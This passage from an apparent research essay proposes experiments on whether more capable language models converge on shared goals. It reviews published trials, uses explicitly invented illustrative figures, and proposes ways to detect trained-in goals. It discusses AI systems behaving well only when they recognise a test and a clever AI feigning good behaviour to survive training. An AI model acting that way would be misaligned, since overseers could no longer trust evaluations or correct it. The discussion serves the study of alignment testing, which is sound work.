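Subtracting W matters because small models answer erratically, and two erratic models often disagree even if they have the same goal. If one model picks an option with probability p, and a model with a different goal picks it with probability q, then S for that choice is (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, for example, S is 0.36.

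The figures below are invented, but they show what independence and convergence would look like.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Independence* | | | |
| Capability lost | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Goal kept after further training | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Separation (S) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| *Convergence* | | | |
| Capability lost | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Goal kept after further training | 70% | 50% | 20% |
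| Separation (S) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Under independence, larger models might hold any goal a little more firmly and choose more decisively, so the separation could rise slightly. Under convergence, an odd goal becomes a greater handicap and less stable as models grow, and models that started with different goals end up making the same choices. On Jessica Taylor's oblique view, the result would fall in between, perhaps with the separation dropping to 0.12 and staying there.

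A falling separation could also come from mimicry, if larger models were better at picking up the values in their training text. To test this, the team could train a second family of models on equally rich text that expresses different values. If each family moved towards the values in its own text, mimicry would explain the result. If both moved towards the same values, that would be evidence that intelligence makes goals converge.

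The team can therefore say in advance what would count as failure. The likelihood version would be in serious doubt, at least for models like these, if the separation fell by more than half from the smallest size to the largest in both families, and both families moved towards the same values. If the separation did not change with size, that would count against convergence up to the largest size tested. The possibility version is much harder to refute. One large model that stayed devoted to chess without losing any capability would support it, but if the team completely failed to train such a model, that might only mean that its methods were poor.

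### Proposals and trials already published

Jeffs, who writes on LessWrong, proposes testing the "Human Worth Hypothesis", the belief that the more intelligent an agent is, the more it will value human wellbeing, however the agent was created. Jeffs expects experiments to disprove the hypothesis and thinks a convincing result would change many minds.

The words about process make the hypothesis too easy to refute. Anyone can train a simple program to drive a taxi around a simulated town with no penalty for hitting pedestrians, and it will learn to run them over as its driving improves, but few optimists would be troubled by this. Jeffs names Aaronson as an explicit believer, but Aaronson expects good things from systems that learn from people, and he admits that he isn't confident. A useful test has to be about minds that developers might build, which is why the experiment with chess and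 paper starts from ordinary language models.

Optimists have also made proposals. *Convergence of human and AI values* predicts that the better an AI gets at reasoning, the more it will converge on values. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* adds the important requirement that this happen without moral material in the training data. It also imagines a superintelligence that arrives in the 1800s, learns the values of the time and permits slavery. Researchers could try a version of this by training models of several sizes only on writing from before the campaign against slavery. If the larger models objected to slavery more, mimicry would be a less convincing explanation. However, a few people had written against slavery even then, and there may not be enough old text to train a very capable model.

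The trials so far don't meet that requirement. The base models that advised against using the fictional species had read modern writing, nearly all of which condemns slavery, and inventing a species doesn't remove what they learned from it. *Preliminary evidence for value convergence in AI models* also reports 180 earlier trials by the same author with models that had received further training, but says this training may have influenced the answers.

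*Are base models aligned by default?* comes closer to a fair test because it compares five sizes of one family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt described one of 28 situations, such as a user asking for a fraudulent email, and ended with "I would choose to". The author measured how much probability each model then gave to words like "refuse" rather than words like "write". The share for refusal rose from 37 per cent in the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 76 per cent in the largest. (The smallest model gave 4 per cent, but the author advises caution about that figure.) The rise fits convergence, but it could also be mimicry, since the larger models may simply be better at predicting what a decent narrator, or a chatbot, would say next. The author also doubts whether a base model can have a goal at all.

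In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions over 54 runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception, power-seeking or harm as a value. Other values were specific to one model. Developers train for most of the shared values, so the agreement is weak evidence of convergence. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also found that models from different companies still differ noticeably. But the self-rewriting method would suit the chess experiment well. Researchers could let a model trained to love chess rewrite its own instructions fifty times, then check whether chess was still in them.

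### What would remain untested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, could produce false signs of convergence. Suppose that a model behaves badly a fraction b of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction q of tests, the rate of bad behaviour that researchers observe is

(1 − q) × b

Suppose that models of every size misbehave in b = 20 per cent of the tests they don't recognise and in none of the tests they do. If a small model recognises 10 per cent of tests and a large one recognises 90 per cent, the observed rate of misbehaviour falls from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. The models seem to behave better as they become more intelligent, although their goals haven't changed. Jeffs sees the same problem, since an AI as clever as a human would understand that good behaviour gets it through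 training.

Harmless goals make this less likely, because a model has little reason to hide a goal like playing chess. For the same reason, researchers would learn little from the experiment about models that do have something to hide. But they could still use it to test methods for finding a model's goals. The team would know which goal it had trained into each model, so it could ask other researchers to work out the goals from the models' internal activity and see how often they were right. If a method failed to find even these goals, researchers shouldn't trust it to find goals that a model is trying to conceal.

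Different goals can produce the same behaviour, even when a model isn't deceiving anyone. A model trained to promote chess might have the goal of getting more people to play, or of doing whatever its trainers score highly, and both goals lead to the same choices as long as the trainers reward promoting chess. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* gives a milder example. Two models can reach the same preferences by different routes, yet differ in how easily instructions change those preferences, depending on what each model learned first. Researchers can design situations in which two suspected goals would lead to different choices, but only for goals they have thought of.

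Trends in current models may also not extend to a superintelligence. In the Qwen3 experiment, the author also measured whether each model's unprompted answers were closer to those it gave "as a moral person" (a positive score) or "as an immoral person" (a negative score). The two smallest models scored −0.04 and −0.25, and the next three scored 0.16, 0.47 and 0.61. The first two scores alone would have suggested that larger models would be worse. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a similar reversal, with reasoning and truthfulness working against each other in small models and together in larger ones. It is a preprint by one author, and its top group contains only three models, but it is another reason not to trust a trend far beyond the model sizes tested. A trend could reverse again above the human range, where people might also be unable to judge the answers.

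No experiment could safely create a stronger party that doesn't need the weaker one, because researchers would have to give an AI enough power to ignore us and wait to see what it did. Jeffs, who wants researchers to start experimenting quickly, makes an exception for cases like this: "There are experiments one should not perform." Researchers could instead put a model in charge of a simulated world, but a very capable model might notice the simulation.
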